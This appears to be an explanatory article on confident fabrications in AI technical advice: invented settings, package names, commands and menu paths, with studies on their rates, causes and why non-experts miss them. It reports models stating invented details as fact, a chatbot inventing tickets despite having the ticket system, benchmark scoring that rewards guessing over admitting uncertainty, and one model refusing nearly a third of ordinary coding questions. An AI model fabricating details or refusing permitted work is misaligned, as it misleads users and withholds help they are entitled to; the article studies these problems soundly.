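# How non-experts detect, and miss, confident fabrications in technical advice from AI

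## What is a confident fabrication in technical advice?

A fabrication is a specific detail that a language model states as fact but that does not exist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage and answer questions by producing likely words one piece at a time. Many people ask these chatbots for technical help, such as how to install a program, which setting to change, or what to type into a terminal. Some answers include a name, command or menu that has never existed, worded as confidently as the correct parts. People usually call these errors hallucinations, but that term also covers many other kinds of error.

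Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, found a small, clear case of fabrication when they asked seven language models to write pwquality.conf, a file that sets the rules for new passwords on Linux computers. Each line of the file has the form "name = value", so "minlen = 8" requires at least eight characters. The Linux login system, PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), applies the rules when someone changes a password. Some of the files the models wrote contained settings that do not exist, such as "check_userpass".

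The official manual page, Arch Linux's *PWQUALITY.CONF(5)*, lists twenty settings, including "usercheck", which tests whether a password contains the user's name. It does not list "check_userpass". The invented name is so similar to the real one that a person who half remembers the manual could easily mistake it for a real setting.

The prompts described password policies in ordinary English, and the researchers wrote the correct file for each policy by hand. Each model then produced five files per policy from the description alone and five more with a link to the manual in the prompt. A program compared the files setting by setting with the hand-written version and with each other, and counted setting names that do not exist in the software. Some policies also included requirements that a good answer leaves out because pwquality.conf cannot enforce them, such as a limit on the rate of login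 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini did best, each inventing fewer than one setting per file on average. Cohere's model invented the most. Bloom, an older open-access model, invented none, but only because it returned blank files. On average, the models invented more settings when the policy was long and mostly unenforceable, and Meta's Llama 3 did worst on that policy. When the policy only restated the Linux defaults, DeepSeek's model invented nothing.

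Supplying the manual made invented settings slightly less common with DeepSeek, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, but more common with Gemini, o3-mini and especially Cohere. Vaidya and colleagues do not explain the difference. The prompt contained a link to the manual rather than its text, which may matter because a model that could not open the link would have gained very little from it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and five files per policy is a small sample, so the ranking is a poor guide to current systems.

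The researchers also looked at what happens when such a file goes into use. PAM ignored "check_userpass" and enforced the valid lines around it, so they treat a file with a few invented settings as working exactly like the same file without them. (Their own overview table is more cautious and says PAM "may" reject such entries.)

Whether the invented line does harm depends on what the user wanted it to do. The real username check is on by default, so someone who tried to turn it on with "check_userpass" would be protected anyway. Other checks are off by default. Suppose an administrator wants to keep people's real names out of their passwords, and a model supplies the line "check_realname = 1" (a constructed example; the nearest real setting is "gecoscheck"). If PAM skips that line too, the rule never takes effect, and the administrator sees no error message.

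### Fabrication and its neighbours

Researchers use "hallucination" for much more than invented names. Vaidya and colleagues include wrong values for real settings. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) includes cases where a model writes a different sorting method from the one the user asked for, although both methods are real. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it likens a program to a mind that perceives things. The broad definition also has a more practical drawback for studying how people catch errors, because it groups together mistakes that readers would have to catch in different ways.

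Outdated advice is the error most similar to confident fabrication, but its details were correct until the software changed. For example, Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from text files, changes which settings and syntax it accepts between versions. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), several models wrote settings that Amazon's cloud plug-in had deprecated, and one model, CodeLlama 13B, sometimes wrote in the syntax of Terraform 0.11 and 0.12. A reader who searches for an outdated detail will find old pages that confirm it, while a search for a fabricated one should find nothing unless other people have copied it from a model.

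In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), old documentation accounts for very few of the non-existent settings in model-written Terraform files. The study compared the unsupported items in these files with Terraform's recorded specifications, including past ones. Of the unsupported arguments, 94.8% had apparently never existed in any version. The figure was 98.1% for blocks, which are groups of arguments, and 100% for resources, the cloud components themselves.

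A wrong diagnosis differs from a fabrication because every detail in the answer can be real. In a hypothetical case, a user complains of slow Wi-Fi and the model correctly explains how to change the router's channel, but the cause is a damaged cable. The user could look up each step and still not find the mistake.

The password study also contains real settings used wrongly. In three of the five files for one prompt, Cohere's model left out the equals sign and wrote "minlen 8". Vaidya and colleagues found that a real setting with an invalid value does more damage than an invented setting. When they set "minlen" to a word instead of a number, the first attempt to change a password failed with an error message. PAM then ignored the whole file, including the correct lines, and used its default rules.

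Saying that something "does not exist" also requires a point of reference, and a list of known items may be incomplete. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an automatic checker that compares the options in a typed command with those it can extract from the installed tool. It rejected 198 of 1,986 valid commands, each time because the extraction had missed a real option. A person who concludes that the AI made something up because they can't find it can make the same mistake.

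### What kinds of detail do models invent?

Any item that a reader could in principle look up can be fabricated. Most documented examples come from programming, where researchers can automatically check names against a public list. Menu paths and product features are harder to check in bulk, so the examples of those below are made up for illustration.

- Package names. A package is a piece of ready-made software that a programmer installs by name from a public store, the package registry. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", which does not exist on the npm registry, and 16 of them played along. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of options and even a security tip. Here the user's question contained the false name and the models built on it; models also produce false package names unprompted, at rates that researchers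 have measured.
- Commands and options. An option can be real in one place and fictitious in another. In Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, "git commit --amend" is a valid command and "git push --amend" is not (constructed).
- Settings, such as "check_userpass".
- Menu paths. "Open Settings, then Network, then Advanced, and turn on Stable Mode", for a router with no such switch (constructed).
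- Web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the addresses that code-writing models gave for packages in the programming language Go. More than half of those on github.com, the site that hosts many of these packages, were inventions. The site was the right one, and the page on it was not there.
- Product features. A model explains how to export a year of readings from a fitness watch whose app has no export function (constructed).
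- Support policies. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's actual policy ruled out.

One answer often contains several fabrications. For example, the AI gives a false package name, then a false command to install it and false options to configure it. Because these details are consistent with one another, they can seem to corroborate each other, although they all depend on the same invented name.

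### Who is a non-expert?

A non-expert is a person who lacks the knowledge to judge the advice at hand, whatever they know about other subjects. A programmer with twenty years' experience may spot a false Python function at a glance and then follow an invented menu path on a home router, because she has never had reason to learn the router's menus. The password study similarly focuses on administrators without adequate training or experience, who may well be competent in other parts of their job.

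Using a model can keep a person from becoming an expert. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a safer command line, argues that people who give instructions in plain language no longer need to learn the tools and their options. Because they are less familiar with the logic of what runs, they find it harder to predict what might go wrong and to notice when it does. For example, if a script puts files in an unexpected folder, someone who wrote the commands by hand might find the problem while tracing them, but someone who only described the task might not notice for a long time. The paper bases this argument on reasoning about design, not on measurements of users.

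Technical knowledge includes knowing where to look things up. An administrator who has forgotten all twenty password settings but knows that the manual page exists can find out in a minute whether "check_userpass" is a real setting. Someone who has never heard of manual pages can judge only from the answer itself.

### Three things called confidence

People say that a chatbot was "confident" about something false, and the word can refer to three different things.

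The first is internal probability. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose a model gives "check" a probability of 0.5, then "_user" 0.6, then "pass" 0.4. The probability of "check_userpass" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. This number measures how likely the name is to follow the preceding text, not whether the setting exists, and it can be low even when the answer is right. For example, Linux treats "minlen=8" and "minlen = 8" as identical, but a model divides its probability between the two spellings, so each gets only part of the probability of the setting they both express. Chatbot users do not normally see these numbers.

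Expressed confidence is how certain an answer's wording sounds. "Add this line to the file" sounds more certain than "I think the setting may be called something like this". Technical formats leave little room to express doubt. A setting in pwquality.conf is just a name and a value, though a model could add a warning in a comment after a "#" sign. Without that warning, a guessed setting looks the same as a well-documented one.

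Perceived confidence is how certain the advice seems to the reader, and it can depend on more than the wording. When asked about a non-existent package called "@secure-io/sanitize", one model in *Refusing the Impossible* attributed it to Microsoft. The paper argues that this false attribution removes the reader's reason to check the registry. That is plausible, but the study tested models, not readers.

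### Calibration, trust and reliance

A source is well calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Out of 100 answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident at that level by 30 percentage points. The same test applies to readers' confidence. Readers who feel 80% sure of answers that are right half the time are miscalibrated, even if the model never stated a number. Calibration applies only to a set of answers, which is one reason the idea is hard to use for someone who has a single reply about a broken printer.

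Trust is a user's attitude that the system's advice is dependable, and reliance is acting on that advice. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) makes this distinction between attitude and behaviour, and treats trust as an influence on reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, and cites earlier findings that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system. For example, an administrator who doubts the chatbot but pastes in its file because it is late on a Friday is relying on it without much trust.

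Researchers measure trust and reliance separately. In the experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users report their trust after each problem. The experiment measures reliance by how often they switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own first decision. This measure does not fully apply to non-experts with technical questions, because they often have no first decision to switch from.

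Whether reliance is a mistake depends on the advice:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A good overall result can hide overreliance. If 16 of 20 answers are right and a user follows all 20, he does well 80% of the time but also accepts all four wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this compliance and sets a stricter standard, under which the user must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, notes that overreliance is a particular danger when people cannot make that distinction, as non-experts by definition cannot.

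These definitions treat a piece of advice as either right or wrong, but technical answers are usually a mix of both. A password file may have six correct lines and one invented one, and the best response is to keep the six and delete the invented one. A user can over-rely on the invented line by pasting in the whole file, or under-rely on the correct lines by throwing it all away.

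## Why do language models invent technical details, and how often?

A language model generates real and invented package names the same way, piece by piece, without looking up the finished name. Unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool or a list of valid names, an invented name can end up in the answer just because it follows the pattern of real ones.

A very small error can turn a real name into a false one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models. When asked for code that monitors a running program, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with two packages under the name of OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes such tools on npm, the package registry for JavaScript. "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node" exists, but "@opentelemetry/auto" does not. The false name is the beginning of the real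 one, with a closing quotation mark after "auto" where the real name continues with a hyphen.

In another answer, the same model used a real package, "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http", and a nonexistent one, "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger". In both names, the word "exporter" comes first, followed by the kind of data and then the format or tool that receives it. A programmer who knew this convention but had never seen the list of packages would have no reason to doubt either name.

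Naming conventions mislead models most where they are only partly regular. Python programmers install an image library as "opencv-python" but load it as "cv2". Churilov suggests that models learn to use the informal name in install commands from tutorials and forum posts that mention only that name. He also cites Ember, a JavaScript framework with parts named like "@ember/service". The name looks like a separate package, and models tell people to install it, but Ember ships those parts only inside its main package.

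Chance also plays some role, but many false names still appear when a model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Most chatbots sometimes pick a less likely piece, and a setting called temperature controls how often. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, made eight small open models always pick the most likely piece. The average share of invented Python packages fell from 24.7% to 19.3%, and for Ruby, another programming language, from 38.2% to 30.3%. With the smallest DeepSeek model, the Python figure rose.

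In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of language. They would expect similar errors from a model that wrote in some other order. Writing one piece at a time can lead a model to start a sentence that it has no correct way to finish, but they don't think this explains the whole problem, because people also produce one word at a time.

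### Facts that appear only once

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and its argument follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers and often try to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

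They start from an easier task than writing, which is to sort given statements into valid ones and errors. Their imaginary test contains half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can take it, because one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof then links the two tasks:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

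Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to its likelier statements and their actual share of the training text. When |V|/|E| and δ are both small, a model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will get at least about 20% wrong when it writes.

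Birthdays are an extreme case. If the training text contains no information about certain people's birthdays, the model can do no better than chance at sorting right dates from wrong ones, so its error rate at sorting is close to one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The formula therefore gives an error rate of nearly 100% when the model states a birthday, about the same as naming a date at random.

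A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. Its answers would then no longer resemble the text it learned from, so δ would be large and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from an older method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a biologist catches many species only once, there are probably many others she has not caught.

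Technical details vary in the same way. Thousands of tutorials repeat the command that installs a popular package, while an obscure option may appear on a single manual page. A finding by Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* fits this explanation. They gave a chatbot to engineers building a large exhibition network, and it often wrote faulty configurations for devices whose manuals are not public. They did not measure how much rarer such errors were for well-documented devices.

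The theory does not predict a rate for package names or settings, because these are not arbitrary the way birthdays are. A package's name usually relates to its purpose, which helps a model guess correctly but also makes its wrong guesses believable.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid, so that a false statement cannot have come from it. Real training text contains mistakes, so the authors expect real error rates to be higher.

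### Software that changes and products that look alike

Outdated text is another source of wrong details. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini how to configure the security features in Safari, Apple's web browser. The answer directed the user to "Preferences" in the Safari menu, which no longer existed there. Training text includes both old and new instructions, and may contain far more pages about the old version.

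Prakash and colleagues suspect that models also mix up details of products with similar features, such as different companies' steps for recovering an account. In an example from Nakamura and Eguchi, an engineer asked a chatbot for basic commands for a Cisco 8000 series router, and it wrote them for IOS XE, one of Cisco's operating systems. That series runs IOS XR, which has a different command structure.

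Outdated text probably causes more of the problem for some software than for others. In the Terraform files that *IaC Generation with LLMs* examined, old versions accounted for very few of the unsupported settings. Outdated text may matter more for browser and phone menus, which companies often rename and move, but the Safari study did not separate old menu paths from invented ones.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

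Developers have methods that reduce these errors in post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests end up favouring guesses.

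Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the name of a setting, and a right answer earns one point. If wrong answers lose no points, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher. If a wrong answer loses three points, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and abstaining is better.

| Chance of being right | Average score when errors cost nothing | Average score when an error costs 3 points |
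| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and no answer scores zero, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, a penalty of *c* points puts the threshold at *c*/(1 + *c*), so the test's designer can set how sure a model should be before it answers.

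In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) proposed scoring of this kind, with one point for a correct answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative mark for an error. In a later talk of the same title, Vempala (2026) called for "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty.

Programming tests often have the same flaw. If a test runs each program and counts how many work, a program that loads a non-existent package gets the same score as a blank page, so guessing a likely package name doesn't lower the score.

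This also helps to explain why fabrications are so specific. Kalai and colleagues compare them to the bluffs of students in written exams, who write "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Three chatbots also each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation. None of these chatbots searched the web.

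The scoring argument is plausible, but it does not show how much fabrication scoring causes. To find out, developers would have to train the same model twice, once with penalties for errors and once without, and compare how often each version invents details.

### How often do models invent package names?

Invented package names are the best-measured kind of fabrication. The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025), collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models, as Churilov reports. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

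*PackMonitor* (2026) reports that the samples contained over a million package recommendations in answer to roughly 40,000 questions. The recommendations included 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of those names each appeared in only one model's output. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) notes that Spracklen and colleagues also found fewer inventions at lower temperatures, which agrees with the later result from small models.

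Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, gives the share of package mentions that are false and the share of answers that contain at least one false package for each model.

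| Model | False share of package mentions | Answers with a false package | Refusals | Non-refused answers with a false package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

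(The last column follows from the two before it. The others are Churilov's figures.)

The rate per answer is lower than the rate per mention because many answers do not name any package. If 60 of 100 answers name one package each, the other 40 name none, and three of the names are false, the rate is 5% of mentions but 3% of answers. The rate per mention is more useful for deciding how far to trust a given package name, while the rate per answer measures how often a person who asks for help will get a false one.

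GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate of false packages per answer but the highest rate per mention. The rankings differ because almost a third of its answers were refusals, which Churilov defines as answers where the model declined or returned no usable code. A refusal cannot contain a false package, so it lowers the rate per answer but doesn't affect the rate per mention. When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per answer is in the middle of the group. It may also have refused the harder questions, which would make its rate on the remaining ones misleadingly low. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning effort to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

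The rates also depend on the questions. Invented packages accounted for 4.38% to 5.95% of package mentions in Python and 1.67% to 2.93% in JavaScript. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher rate. Churilov thinks newer models have learned npm's naming style better than Python's mixture of styles, but he did not test this. All five models also had higher rates on questions written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow.

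### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and 104 of them came from all five models. These shared names make up less than 5% of the list but about 42% of false mentions (2,699 of 6,363, adding up his figures). Of the 104, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character.

These numbers would be unlikely if each model made mistakes at random. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same public tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions in the same way. In either case, one company could not get rid of a shared false name by itself, and a person who checks a package name by asking a second chatbot may get the same false name again.

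Some pairs of models overlap more than others in the names they invent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 invented names, about a third of all those that either model produced. The two Claude models overlapped much less, although they come from the same company.

### Corrections and comparisons

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher figures of 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions and 127 names shared by all five models. Their package lists predated the test, so some new packages were counted as invented. A more common error was to treat the name that correct code uses to load a package as the name of the package itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new version removed 296 of 1,394 supposedly false mentions, including 189 that came from this second error.

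For the new figures, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries in November 2026. He counted a name as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He still counted a name as invented if someone had registered the package after the model named it. The old count of 127 shared names was unreliable even by its own method, because the stored data gave 139.

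Djire and colleagues describe another mistake of this kind, which is to count modules that come with Python, such as "os" and "math", as inventions because PyPI, Python's package registry, does not list them. This raised the measured rates of invented Python packages in their tests by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same mistake in his earlier data and found no cases. The difference may come from the task, since Djire and colleagues asked for a bare list of packages and Churilov took the names from code.

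The corrections make it harder to compare 2026 with 2024. Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. But his method of extracting names comes from Spracklen and colleagues, whose figures have not gone through the same corrections. His original method gives 4.61% to 6.08% on the new answers, close to the old commercial average of 5.2%, so some of the apparent progress may come from better counting.

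An open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones, but the small models that people can run on their own computers do not. In tests by Djire and colleagues, the share of recommended packages that did not exist ranged from 16.1% (Mistral-7b) to 47.9% (Qwen-1.5b). The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. When the researchers put false package names into the question, the rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, which suggests that users who only half remember a package's name may be at greater risk.

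Churilov's figures also cover only models that could not look things up, and he notes that retrieval could eliminate such errors. But the questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, and these rates may not apply to them.

### Commands, menus and repairs

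Other kinds of technical advice have no registry to check against, so researchers usually have users, experts or another language model judge the answers. Because these judgements cover every kind of error, they cannot show how many of the errors are inventions.

The network study comes closest to measuring invention, because its chatbot could send commands to real devices. The chatbot had no list of valid commands, so it had to produce them from training. Over two weeks in the summer of 2025, it sent 1,427 commands to equipment from four manufacturers, and 213 of them (14.9%) failed with a syntax error. This figure includes invented commands, but also real commands sent to the wrong type of device and real parts combined incorrectly. It leaves out commands that ran without an error but did the wrong thing.

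Some of the chatbot's other errors were plainly fabrications. One engineer asked for the names of certain team members, which were not in the chatbot's documents, and every name it gave was wrong. Another asked for the tickets, or task records, assigned to an organisation, and the chatbot invented every ticket in its answer, although it had access to the ticket system. Nakamura and Eguchi could not find the cause. Evidently, a model may fail to use the right source even when it has access to it.

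The 105 engineers rated 389 of the chatbot's 4,007 answers and judged 265 of them (68.1%) helpful. They chose which answers to rate, so the figure may not hold for the 90% they didn't rate. An answer that seems helpful can also contain a mistake nobody has noticed. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Even the junior engineers had more technical background than most people who ask a chatbot about their home network.

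The most detailed evidence for ordinary users is older. Prakash and colleagues collected 1,244 answers to questions about passwords, antivirus programs, scams and similar topics, and five security researchers rated them. GPT-4 gave 900 of the answers, and 73% were fully accurate. The rate was 76% for factual questions and 69% for how-to questions. Llama 3 and Gemini answered only the 172 questions on which GPT-4 had fallen short in some way, so the study does not give overall rates for them.

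The most common problem across the three models was wrong or incomplete steps through menus and settings, with 169 cases. Prakash and colleagues describe many of these steps as fabricated, but the count also includes outdated and missing steps. GPT-4 gave accurate, complete and relevant answers to only 44% of questions about particular products, compared with 60% of other questions. Gemini also claimed that AVG Mobile Security for iOS, a real app, did not exist. All three models are now out of date, so the percentages describe past performance.

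A more recent paper, *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), used 991 questions from Reddit about broken phones and computers, and lost data. Repair specialists with over ten years' experience wrote a solution for each question, and a second group of specialists checked the solutions. Six models then answered the questions in English and in Bangla.

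GPT-5.4 did best, with an overall score of 0.84 out of 1 for data recovery in English. The score is an average of correctness, completeness, practicality and safety, and even an answer with the lowest marks gets 0.15, so 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the answers were right. Phone repair was the hardest area. GPT-5.4's English answers there averaged about 3.3 out of 5 for correctness, and those of Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, about 2.3 (both calculated from the scores for each type of fault). A 3 means the answer is partly accurate but misses important technical points. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 scored below 0.25 out of 1 for safety on phone repair.

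Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, did all the grading. It comes from the same company as the winner, and human experts did not check its marks, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking. The test also measures errors in general, not just invented details. When the researchers read low-scoring answers, they found bad advice about real tools and parts, including advice to run disk repair tools before copying a failing drive and battery instructions with no clear point at which to stop and see a technician.

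GPT-5.4's answers about broken phones scored much higher on completeness (about 4.4 out of 5) than on correctness. The grading model had the specialist's solution only when it graded correctness. It graded completeness from just the question and the answer, which are also all that the phone's owner has.

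## Why does the answer itself not give the error away?

A reader can only recognise a false technical detail by comparing it with something, and the answer itself rarely supplies that comparison. Howard Oakley, who blogs about Macs, asked Google's AI five troubleshooting questions for The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025). When he asked how to reset the permissions on a user's home folder, it told him to hold Command-R to start the Mac in Recovery Mode, open Terminal (the app for typed commands), enter "resetpassword" and then press a button labelled "Reset Home Directory Permissions and ACLs".

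Oakley knew that Macs with Apple's own chips do not use Command-R to enter Recovery Mode. He also knew that "resetpassword" opens a tool for people who have forgotten their password, that the tool has no button for resetting permissions, and that Mac users no longer reset permissions. He accused the AI of making things up, but he noticed that it linked to support content from 2011, so the button may be outdated rather than invented.

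All of his objections came from his own knowledge. A reader without that knowledge would see a sensible sequence of steps, in which a special startup mode leads to a tool with a button for exactly this problem.

### Names that fit the pattern

Invented names usually look right, so a non-expert who judges a name by its appearance will usually miss the error. For MacMost's video tutorial *Why AI Can't Replace Tech Help (Yet)*, the presenter asked ChatGPT for Terminal commands that change how the Mac's desktop looks. Some suggestions were useful, but one used "FXEnableSnapToGrid", a setting he could not find anywhere. The name is easy to believe because "FX" begins the names of real settings for the Mac's file manager, and "Snap to Grid" is a real way of arranging icons.

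Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 1,000 technical names in a chatbot's answers are invented. A novice can judge a name only by whether it fits the usual pattern, which helps little if 95% of real names and 90% of invented ones fit. An expert can also notice that a name is unfamiliar, which might be true of 10% of real names and 90% of invented ones.

| What the reader notices | Real names (of 960) | Invented names (of 40) | Chance that the name is invented |
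| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice: it fits the pattern | 912 | 36 | 3.8% |
| Novice: it does not fit | 48 | 4 | 7.7% |
| Expert: it is unfamiliar | 96 | 36 | 27% |
| Expert: it is familiar | 864 | 4 | 0.5% |

When a name fits the pattern, the novice's estimate of the chance that it is fabricated should fall only from 4% to 3.8%, so the cue is almost useless. When the expert sees an unfamiliar name, her estimate rises from 4% to 27%. Most unfamiliar names are still real, so she has to look them up, but she knows which names to check first. Unfamiliarity can't help the novice this way because nearly all the names are new to him.

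A low error rate per detail can also mean a high error rate per answer. If an answer contains 12 details, each with a 4% chance of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.96^12, or about 39%. But real errors often come in groups. If all 12 details depended on one name, the chance of an error would be 4%, but an error in the name would make all 12 details wrong.

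### Detail and fluency as signs of competence

People often treat detail as a sign that a speaker knows the subject. Bell and Loftus tested this with mock jurors in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (1988). They gave participants a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, with conflicting eyewitness accounts. The relative amount of detail in the accounts affected how credible participants found each side's witnesses and how they divided the blame.

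Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a further study that the two researchers published in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant and a defence witness said he was not the culprit. The culprit had dropped some shopping, which the defence witness described in one version as "a few store items" and in the other as a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness said she could not remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one.

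When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the shopping, the detail made no statistically significant difference. Bell infers that the students used the detail to compare the witnesses' memories, and assumed that someone who remembered the sweets would also remember the face. That assumption may be wrong, because in a 1981 study he cites, people who identified a culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details. He also reports that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty.

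These results only partly apply to technical advice. A chatbot user usually has one answer and nothing to compare it with, which is closer to the condition where detail had no clear effect. The user does have two answers to compare when a friend says "it's somewhere in the settings" and the chatbot gives a full menu path. Technical advice also needs detail, because nobody can follow an instruction that leaves out the name of the setting. Users therefore have a good reason to prefer the specific answer, even though the name may be invented.

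Fluent text has a similar advantage. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* summarises the most common explanation: people learn from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true, and then treat ease as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance and the black ones more often, whether or not the statements were true.

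The evidence for visual contrast is weaker than this experiment suggests. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, call the results of such manipulations mixed, while the effect of repetition is very robust. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before.

Researchers disagree about whether knowledge prevents this. The two main models use three probabilities: K, that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge; F, that the person accepts the statement because it feels easy or familiar; and G, that the person guesses "true" when neither happens. If people search their knowledge first, the chance of accepting a false statement is (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]. If they rely on ease or familiarity first, the chance is F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

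With the illustrative values K = 0.8, F = 0.4 and G = 0.5, a knowledgeable person accepts 14% of false statements under the first model and 46% under the second. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) found that the second model fitted its data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised both models and ran two new experiments with 324 participants, and the results favoured the first model. Schmidt and Heck's three experiments lean towards the second model but do not rule out the first.

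For a person with no relevant knowledge, K is zero, and both formulas become F + (1 − F) × G. With the same values for F and G, that person accepts 70% of statements, whether they are true or false. Anything that makes the text easier to accept raises both acceptance rates equally, so it doesn't help the reader tell true from false.

In the experiments, participants only had to judge whether general statements, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", were true. A chatbot's answer may repeat an invented name in the install command, the settings and the explanation, which could make the name feel more familiar. The experiments did not test that kind of repetition.

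### Easy to follow is not the same as correct

Clear layout and short steps show only that an answer is readable. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) measured readability and correctness separately in *Helping the Helper*. They collected questions older adults had asked about their phones and tablets, such as why a video no longer rotated with the phone. GPT-4o then asked for missing context, rephrased each question and wrote a solution. The researchers compared these solutions with ones that had worked, and rated 68.8% correct, 14.6% partially correct and 16.7% incorrect.

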